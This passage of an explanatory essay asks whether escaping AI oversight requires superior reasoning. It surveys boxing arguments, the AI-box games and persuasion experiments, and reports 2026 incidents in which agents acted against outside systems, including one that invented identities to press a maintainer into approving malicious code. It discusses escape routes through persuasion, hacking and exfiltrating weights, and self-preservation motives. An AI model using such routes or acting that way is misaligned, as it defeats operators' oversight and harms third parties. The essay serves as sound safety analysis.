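# Would an AI need to outthink its operators to escape oversight?

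## What the escape argument says, and the terms it uses

An AI model runs on a computer with no internet connection, and its operators want to keep it there. Long before any system could try to escape, many writers on AI risk argued that a system that reasons better than its operators will persuade one of them to release it or find a flaw in the machine that holds it, and that nobody will be able to call it back once it is on the internet. For years this escape argument rested on thought experiments. In 2026 laboratories disclosed real cases, including those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Whether such cases support the argument depends on the claim made at each step and on what counts as escape.

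### Five premises

In the list below, the operators are the people and organisation that run an AI system and are responsible for it.

1. The system has a goal that its operators' oversight obstructs.
2. The operators try to confine the system.
3. The system reasons better than the operators do.
4. A better reasoner will find a way out, by persuasion or by hacking.
5. Once the system is on the internet, nobody can recall it.

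If all five hold, confinement will fail against a system cleverer than its operators, and it only has to fail once.

The AI in the first premise is an agent. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent works on a task over many steps. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions to bring about a result and tries another route when one is blocked. Oversight is the operators' ability to see what the system does and to correct or stop it.

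The goal need not be hostile or unusual. Suppose a firm sets an agent to sell as many umbrellas as it can. The agent can't sell umbrellas if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this reasoning, which philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that acquiring resources, staying in operation and resisting interference help with almost any objective. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) applied the idea to the testing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. It argued that testing such a system might itself be unsafe, because some natural goals would give the system incentives to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet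 or talk its developers into something dangerous. A later post, *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* (2022), says that "Escape into the Internet is probably an instrumental goal".

These are all claims about tendencies, and until recently the evidence for them in actual models was limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, and it predates the models behind the 2026 disclosures.

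The second premise concerns confinement, which is called boxing in the older literature. *AI Boxing*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum devoted largely to AI risk, defines it as isolating a powerful AI from the outside world, except for limited communication with a human liaison. Containment, a broader term, means technical limits on what a system can reach, whatever it is trying to do. Today it usually takes the form of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions should have no outside effect. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that execute a model's actions, such as editing a slide presentation.

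This arrangement differs from the sealed machine of the thought experiment. The model usually runs elsewhere and is connected to the sandbox, which holds only the computer where the model's commands take effect. Under the rules for outside testers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a sandbox for security tests should by default permit only one outside connection, the link to the model. An agent can therefore break out of a sandbox without the model moving. For the model to move, somebody or something has to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

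Developers also add safeguards to their models, meaning filters, instructions and monitors that prevent or catch harmful actions. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software is one example. Safeguards are distinct from containment, such as a missing network cable. The difference matters most during testing, because testers often switch off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do. The sandbox then has to contain the model without them.

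### From better reasoning to a way out

The fourth premise describes two ways a confined system that reasons better than its operators might escape, since better reasoning alone does not get it out. The first is to win the consent of a gatekeeper, a person whose approval the system needs to reach the outside world. It might do this with honest arguments or by social engineering, which means deceiving people into granting access or approval. The second is hacking, which means using a weakness in a computer system to gain access without authorisation.

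Testers measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises. As Anthropic describes them, testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag, and the testers don't tell it how. The operators have therefore told the agent to get past barriers, and an agent that goes too far may have no aim beyond the one they gave it. The first premise can still hold, because a limit on where the agent may look obstructs its search for the flag.

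Proponents of the argument concede that some forms of confinement would work. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents, write that operators could bury the computers in concrete and let nobody near them, but the AI would then be "safe, but useless". They argue that people build advanced AI because they want something from it, so they will leave a channel open, and whatever passes through it can do harm as well as good. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that may speak only to one person, Alice, who builds the inventions it describes without fully understanding them, which lets the system act in the physical world through her.

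This argument is stronger than the bare claim that a clever system can break out of confinement, and it reaches a different conclusion. Alice never releases the system, but confinement still fails at its purpose because the system's designs take effect outside its sealed machine. The argument also allows for degrees of risk. A channel that carries only a yes or a no gives Alice much less to build than one that carries blueprints, and operators can trade usefulness for safety at many points between the two. "A better reasoner will find a way out" follows from "no useful channel is perfectly safe" only with the added premise that the system's advantage is large compared with the narrowness of the channel.

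The last premise is that a breach would lead to catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect such an event, describes a hypothetical case in which researchers notice that a system is using unusual amounts of computing power, but by the time they try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere.

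Uuk and colleagues report a classification by Charlotte Stix and colleagues that sorts failures of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" scores low on both. "Bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still stop, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The escape argument is a prediction of strict loss of control, which an internet connection alone does not produce. If the weights exist only in the operators' data centre, the operators can still shut the model down, provided they notice in time and the agent has not taken over the controls.

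### Four events that people call escape

Much public confusion about the 2026 cases comes from the word "escape". *AI escaped its sandbox*, an explainer for people who do not write software, says many readers take it to mean an AI copying itself to other servers and running there on its own. The word can refer to at least four kinds of event. The examples in the table are invented.

| What happens | Example | What has not happened |
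|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches a forbidden network | An agent that should work offline finds that web pages load, reads a weather forecast and returns to its task. | It has altered nothing outside. Its operators can see the visit in the log, and its weights are where they were. |
| The agent acts on outside systems without permission | An agent with permission to look up hotel prices online cancels a stranger's booking to free a room. | It has crossed no network barrier, because its operators gave it the connection. They are watching it work, and its weights have not moved. |
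| Agents run without the operators' knowledge | An agent starts further agents on idle computers in its company's own building, and they work through the weekend unnoticed. | They have reached no forbidden network and touched no outside system. No weights have left the company. |
| The agent copies the weights out | An agent that sends nightly backups to a contractor adds a file containing its own weights. | It has used only a connection and a storage account that were open to it. The operators find the file the next morning, before anybody has run it. |

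Specialists have separate names for the last two. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. "Self-exfiltration" means a model copying its own weights out of its operators' control. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict test for unauthorised action, which counts only observable effects outside the agent's authority, not forbidden intentions or blocked attempts.

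The organisations that disclosed incidents in 2026 had to make some of these distinctions themselves. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations, but it states that no model escaped its sandbox, because the testers had allowed internet access. Anthropic likewise reported unauthorised access to outside systems without self-exfiltration. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) mentions an earlier episode of the opposite kind, in which a model left its sandbox on instruction and hacked no third party.

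The four events make one another easier. An agent with a forbidden connection can reach more outside systems, and a copy of the weights on somebody else's hardware could run for a long time before the original operators learned of it. But the events support different parts of the argument. A sandbox escape is evidence that a system can find a way out. Showing that nobody can recall the system requires far more evidence. A copy must be running on hardware the operators do not control, and they must be unable to get anyone to shut it down.

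### The locksmith and the unlocked door

A neighbour who finds a stranger in the kitchen of a house cannot tell from that alone whether the stranger knows anything about locks. The stranger may have picked the lock, or the owner may have left the door open, in which case anyone could have walked in.

The locksmith's skill corresponds to an AI system's capability, which is what it could do if given the opportunity. The open door corresponds to access: the networks, accounts, tools and permissions that the system has been given or can reach. Uuk and colleagues make the same distinction between "intrinsic" factors in loss of control, which are a system's capabilities and propensities, and extrinsic ones, such as its permissions and the setting in which people use it. Anthropic relied on this distinction when it wrote that the models in its July disclosure "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

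A capable agent can also expand its own access. It may start with one minor account and obtain others, so operators who grant a small permission have to consider what further access the agent could gain from it.

The escape argument assumes that the operators have secured every route out. Its third and fourth premises, which concern capability, matter only where containment is in place. If an operator has left a connection open, a system can reach the internet without outthinking anyone. So even if the argument is sound, it shows only that superior reasoning would be enough for escape, not that escape requires it.

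Besides capability and access, escape depends on what the system is trying to achieve and how closely people are watching it. METR organises its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). Uuk and colleagues note that strong enough safety measures might keep a system with the wrong goals controllable, and that a system that robustly pursued its developers' aims would remain controllable anyway.

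*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on 29 tasks and combines the results into one score each for misaligned motives, operational capabilities and weakened control. It then multiplies the three scores, so one low score keeps the product low, just as one false premise would defeat the escape argument. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of about 0.08, although their average is above 0.6.

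Multiplying the factors is a choice about how to score, however, and reading them separately is safest only when they do not affect one another. In the escape argument they do, because its fourth premise amounts to the claim that enough capability will weaken control from the inside. If that is right, an operator who measures strong containment around a modest system has learned little about how well the same containment would hold a much more capable one.

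## Why early writers thought confinement would fail

The writers who first argued that a superior mind would escape confinement meant different things by "superior." Some imagined a mind that thinks faster, some a mind that infers more from the same evidence, and some a system with particular skills. The difference matters because operators may be able to limit one advantage without limiting the others.

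### A prisoner with more time

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied to Eric Drexler, who was best known for work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would threaten the existing order, but thought people could hold them behind built-in rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

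At that ratio, a master who takes one minute to reply gives the prisoner almost two years to prepare, and an eight-hour working day lasts about nine centuries. The prisoner need not be any wiser than its masters. Vinge called such a mind "weakly superhuman" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would differ in quality and not just in speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to a single human insight. His point was that most speculation about superintelligence was too tame. But the comparison also limits his own example, because extra time helps only a prisoner that could eventually have found the way out.

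Speed is the advantage that operators control most directly. They own the hardware, and as the philosopher David Chalmers later pointed out, they can slow the AI down. Thinking faster also doesn't make the operators reply faster. If they send ten messages in a month, the AI has ten messages to learn from, even if it does eighty thousand years' worth of thinking about them. Vinge didn't explain how so much thought about so little evidence would produce a plan.

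### More from the same evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity in the position of a confined AI. The stars begin to flicker once a second, and each flicker carries one bit of information. After roughly six weeks, about 4.2 million bits have arrived, enough for one crude picture. The next picture doesn't come for ten years. The people of this Earth, whose average IQ is 140 by present standards, use a series of these pictures to infer much of the physics of the world shown in them. They conclude that they are living in a simulation on a computer in that world. The beings who run the simulation are not very intelligent. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade these beings to give them network access, and gain the means to act in the outside world before the beings suspect anything.

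Yudkowsky argues that operators judge what a confined AI could learn from some data by what they would learn from it themselves. The theoretical limit is far higher than what people achieve. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by their probability), so ten bits could at best pick out one explanation from 1,024 equally likely ones, and twenty bits one from about a million. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If that is even roughly right, limiting an AI's data protects its operators much less than they would expect.

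However, a real system might fall short of the limit on what could be learned. Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with, and a falling apple looks much the same whether the person holding the camera is gullible or paranoid. The humans in the story also start with centuries of physics and biology from their own world, which a mind that had seen only apples would lack. And the story doesn't separate the effect of deeper inference from that of speed. The escape takes three days for the keepers and half a billion years for the humans, a ratio of about sixty billion to one, compared with Vinge's million to one.

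Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, returns to the millionfold ratio, at which a week in the outside world is about 19,500 years of thought for the AI. The chapter sketches one route by which such a mind might get from thinking to physical action. Yudkowsky then notes that this is only the route one human happened to think of, and that a mind with 19,500 years to think might well find a better one. This makes the argument hard to answer, because blocking the route he describes leaves all the others open, and just as hard to test, because operators can't test a box against routes nobody has imagined.

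### A box with a window

In 2010, Chalmers considered building an AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, so that researchers could study it before giving it any access to our world. He called this ideal "leakproof" and concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless. Researchers have to observe the system to get anything from it, and observing it lets out information that affects them. They also have the power to release it. A system that understood human psychology could argue for its release by describing the diseases it would cure, and one forbidden to speak could still behave in ways that made them want to release it.

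Operators would therefore have to stop information leaking in as well. Chalmers advised against talking with the system or giving it human texts, and wanted it to have as few hints as possible that its world had designers. Developers of today's language models can't meet that condition, because they train the models on enormous quantities of human writing. A model trained this way doesn't have to infer what its operators are like from scant evidence.

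Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human intelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He still recommended virtual worlds for the earlier stages, as imperfect but almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body. His argument supports this more moderate advice better than it supports his pessimism. Some information always gets out, but its effect on the observers depends on how much they see and whether any one of them can release the system alone.

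Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats hacking and social manipulation as skills that a superintelligence would have. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his survey of ways to limit such a system, which include boxing it, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of them and argued that even a minimal channel of communication could not be guaranteed safe. His conclusion depends partly on how he defines superintelligence. A system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" is more or less by definition a better hacker than any human, though it would still need a flaw to exploit. A particular AI might not fit that definition, since it could be brilliant at mathematics and poor at lying.

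The table sets out how each author's case about confinement relates to the five premises of the escape argument.

| Author | Advantage claimed | Takes for granted | Argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Speed | The system wants out (1), its operators confine it (2) and it outthinks them (3) | It will find a way out (4) |
| Yudkowsky | Depth of inference, combined with speed | 1 and 2 | The gap in reasoning could be enormous (3), it suffices for escape (4), and the captors learn of it too late (5) |
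| Chalmers | Depth, above all in understanding people | 2 and 3, with 1 as an explicit "if" | 4 |
| Bostrom | Skill in hacking and persuasion | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

All four cases need the first premise, because even a brilliant system would have no reason to leave if it had no use for the outside world. They differ in what an operator could do about them. Slower hardware would address Vinge's case but make the system somewhat less useful. Tests of hacking and persuasion would show how far a given system has the skills Bostrom describes. Nobody has a comparable test for depth of inference in a mind much better than the tester's.

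### Safe and useless

An AI can be sealed off and useless, or useful and acting through somebody like Alice, whether or not it can outwit its operators. Yudkowsky and Soares complain on the If Anyone Builds It website that readers often mistake this dilemma for the claim that a clever AI could manipulate any gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but regard the dilemma as the more general point. They write that checking that a superintelligence's invention does what it is supposed to do and nothing else would be like trying to understand a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong motive to trick the inspectors.

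That comparison suits results that nobody can check, but mathematical proofs can be checked. Even when a proof is too hard for any human to find, a fairly simple program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Operators could therefore choose a statement and allow a confined system to output only a proof of it. The checker would accept or reject the proof and then delete it, so the people outside would learn only whether it was valid.

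An AI that could only output proofs for a machine to check could be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, in applications such as train scheduling. Operators might ask the AI to prove that their own signalling program can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track. If the checker is sound and accepts the proof, they know the program has that property. The AI could withhold a proof, but it could not pass off a false one. It also could not persuade the operators through its writing, because nobody reads what it writes. Yes-or-no answers, which Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2012 as a safer form of output, are just as narrow, but the AI could lie when giving them.

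So the dilemma in its strictest form is false, since a channel can be useful while carrying very little influence. But it still carries some. Given twenty statements it can prove, the system could choose which proofs to supply and so produce any of about a million patterns of acceptance and failure, though the pattern would matter only if somebody outside responded to it. The checker is also software that handles the system's output, and it might have flaws. And a true theorem can mislead people who stated it badly. For example, if they ask only for proof that a railway signalling program never sends two trains onto the same track, a program that never lets any train leave the station would meet that requirement.

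The dilemma returns if the system also writes the signalling program and the railway installs it. The proof still guarantees the property the operators wrote down, but nothing else about what the program does. Most of what people hope to get from advanced AI, such as a new cancer treatment, is more like the program than the proof. How much usefulness people must give up for safety therefore depends on how much valuable work they can put into a form they can check without trusting its author.

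### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove the pessimists' conclusion mathematically. They called a machine containable if some control procedure stops it from acting whenever its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. They then proved that no procedure can correctly judge, for every program, whether running it would harm humans.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues builds on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever.

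1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program and input, it reports after a finite time, and always correctly, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it harms nobody.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Because this works for every T and I, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no perfect harm-checker exists.

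Applying this argument to superintelligence means assuming that the machine can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. The theorem concerns a method that must work for all programs, whereas operators want to know about one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could in principle design a very capable system that doesn't. Melo, Máximo and colleagues make a similar argument in *On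 the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard, but argue that developers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. They would also require every such system to halt.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "cannot tell". The operators would block every program it failed to clear, so they would lose some harmless programs but let no harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. But they argue that engineers can verify only highly restricted programs, which would be no help with problems like epidemics or climate change. The halting problem has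 no bearing on whether this argument about usefulness is right.

The proof depends on a form of confinement that works. Alfonseca and colleagues say that running T can't hurt anyone, because T is isolated from the external world. They show that no perfect filter can read a program and predict its effects. Cutting a computer's connections doesn't require that prediction, because it isolates harmful and harmless programs alike. Whether the isolation is as complete as its builders believe is an engineering question that can't be settled by computability theory.

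A newer version of the argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concedes that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the computation may take too long to be practical. The paper's new result is that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system certified as safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Having a second general AI supervise the first raises the same question about the supervisor. But this result, too, is about all possible systems and modifications taken together. Operators who control the weights can refuse a modification, or try to check the new version before they run it. Gumbau Mezquita also counts boxing among the measures that gain safety by giving up some generality, speed or exactness.

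### One system against the rest of the world

The arguments so far concern one superior mind against a handful of operators. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked why anyone should expect a single system to outpace everyone else. His exchange with Yudkowsky later appeared as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought no sensible investor would believe the plan. He compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team didn't become radically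 more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors, who copy whatever works. He asked why the UberTool story should be any more plausible when the team consists of AI minds, or of just one.

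Yudkowsky answered that a better precedent was the human brain, which did outpace every competitor. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself, which he thought explained why brains took over and Engelbart didn't. He added that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

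Hanson's objection applies most directly to the last step of the escape argument. An escaped system would be much easier to deal with if thousands of organisations had systems nearly as good and could use them to find it and shut it down. The objection is less reassuring for the original operators, because the system has to get past only them, not the whole world. Leaky information also has a drawback, because if every developer soon has a comparable system, the weakest box will be only as secure as the least careful developer makes it.

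### The "quaint" debate

Vinge objected to building rules into a machine because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that something similar has happened to confinement. On If Anyone Builds It, they write that the idea of laboratories trying to keep advanced AI in a box "seems rather quaint". Developers train their models on computers connected to the internet, let them run arbitrary code and give them access to people's email and photographs, because a connected product earns more. This produces far more activity than people can monitor. They argue that a company that held back would leave the future to an AI from somebody more reckless.

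On this account, the escape argument's second premise is false because the operators aren't really trying to confine anything, but that doesn't make the situation any safer. The account also weakens the Cambridge reply to the computability theorem in practice, because although engineers could design a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, developers are selling agents mainly for their ability to write and run code.

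Yudkowsky and Soares overstate how completely developers have abandoned confinement. Developers still build sandboxes, particularly for testing. Yudkowsky and Soares also write that the limits on what AI-run code can do are "regularly broken", but the two 2024 studies they cite concern weaknesses that human attackers could exploit in GPT-4's safety constraints and in the software that connects language models to other programs. The studies are evidence that these safeguards were weak, but in neither did an AI find a way past them by itself.

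## Whether an AI could talk its way out

Persuasion is the half of the fourth premise that doesn't require a flaw in any machine. A confined system only has to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of the AI himself to try to show that this could be done.

### The AI-box games

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the argument that prompted the experiments. One person suggests keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. Another replies that an AI well beyond human ability would just convince them, because "Humans are not secure." The first person can't imagine how, since a gatekeeper can always say no. They agree to test this in a private chat lasting at least two hours. Yudkowsky plays the AI and pays the gatekeeper $10 for keeping him in the box until the end.

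Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so that July for $20. Both let Yudkowsky out.

The players in those games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The AI's player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper freely decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. A system that acted through Alice's inventions would therefore lose this game despite achieving its goal.

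The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may even drop out of character. In other respects the rules favour the AI, because its player decides the result of every test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI provides one that works within the game, and if the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI's player decides what it contains. The single gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and can't consult anybody. Yudkowsky pointed out that a real AI might get out of a badly run laboratory by persuading a night janitor with a phone, but the standard game doesn't include that possibility.

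Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason was that sceptics who knew the arguments would say they wouldn't have fallen for them.

Other people later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped, with three releases in five games overall.

The first two gatekeepers had said that they couldn't imagine what would persuade them, but both gave in. That refutes the claim that no words could move a person who has firmly decided in advance. Because they gave in to a human, persuading them did not require superhuman reasoning.

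It is hard to conclude much more. Even if Yudkowsky had drawn his opponents at random, three successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. But the early players were advocates of boxing who had volunteered to defend it, and the later ones were mostly curious people with money to spare. The prospect of losing thousands of dollars may have made the last two gatekeepers firmer, but one gatekeeper gave way on similar terms, and there were far too few games to tell.

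The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out more ordinary explanations. For example, a gatekeeper might have released the AI to make a point about the danger, knowing that the release would have no real consequences. A real gatekeeper wouldn't have that assurance, and could check some of what the AI said or ask a colleague. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, but left them for others to try.

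### Against champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared actual AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British political proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

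The human side was skilled and well supported. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

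The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale. The shifts in the middle column are relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
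| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The more checkable factual claims a persuader made, the further people's views shifted, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

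This is a modest version of the advantage Vinge gave his prisoner, and operators can take it away. These results suggest that if a gatekeeper accepted only short messages at a human pace, the AI would be about as persuasive as a champion debater, not more so. It might still persuade many gatekeepers. The experiments also ended in May 2026, and newer models may not depend so heavily on volume.

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

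Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

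### Eight weeks of hints

All of those participants were paid to discuss a topic that someone else had chosen. A confined system might instead try to influence its operators gradually, while helping them with other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to that in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a purpose-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. A comparison group used the unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but at the end they had one conversation in which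 an AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When Velez and colleagues treated one survey question as a vote, the covert campaign shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. Although the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, and added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy, 40 per cent of users in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. But users whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert group also rated their chatbot as more biased, and were less willing to keep using it, than people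 who had the unmodified version.

This is fairly reassuring about a system that drops hints to busy engineers, but the chatbot had been told to mention basic income only in passing, at most once in any relevant conversation. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as far as in the eight-week campaign, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. Slanted answers seem to work much better when the person has already raised the subject, as an engineer does by asking a confined system to review its own security arrangements.

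### From an opinion to a broken rule

People's opinions can shift by 13 points on a 100-point scale without anyone acting on them. Releasing an AI is a single act, and an average shift in opinion doesn't show how many people would do it. The closest measure in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is how many people switched from opposing a proposal to supporting it. Among initial opponents, 48 per cent supported the proposal after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

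Nearly half is a lot, but unlike a gatekeeper, whose job is to prevent what the AI is arguing for, these people had no duty to stay opposed. They lost nothing by changing their minds, and nobody had trained them to hold out or told them that their partner might be dangerous. The donations are better evidence in one respect, because people gave up real money, but the most anyone could lose was £1, and it went to a well-known charity.

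Although the effects decay, they could still last long enough for an AI to escape. An advertiser or a political campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they buy or vote, but a confined system needs its gatekeeper to agree only for about as long as it takes to plug in a cable. Operators could require a delay between the decision and the act, and some gatekeepers would probably change their minds in the meantime. How many would do so overnight is unknown, because Hackenburg and colleagues waited at least four months before asking again.

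None of these experiments involved people whose job was to refuse. An accident during a British government test in the summer of 2026 did.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In most runs the agents kept to the exercise, but AISI found that in ten they had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

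Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. AISI ran some models more often than others, so the rates are more informative than the totals. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

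That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. The code of such a project is public and anyone can propose changes to it, but a change is added only if a maintainer approves it. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused.

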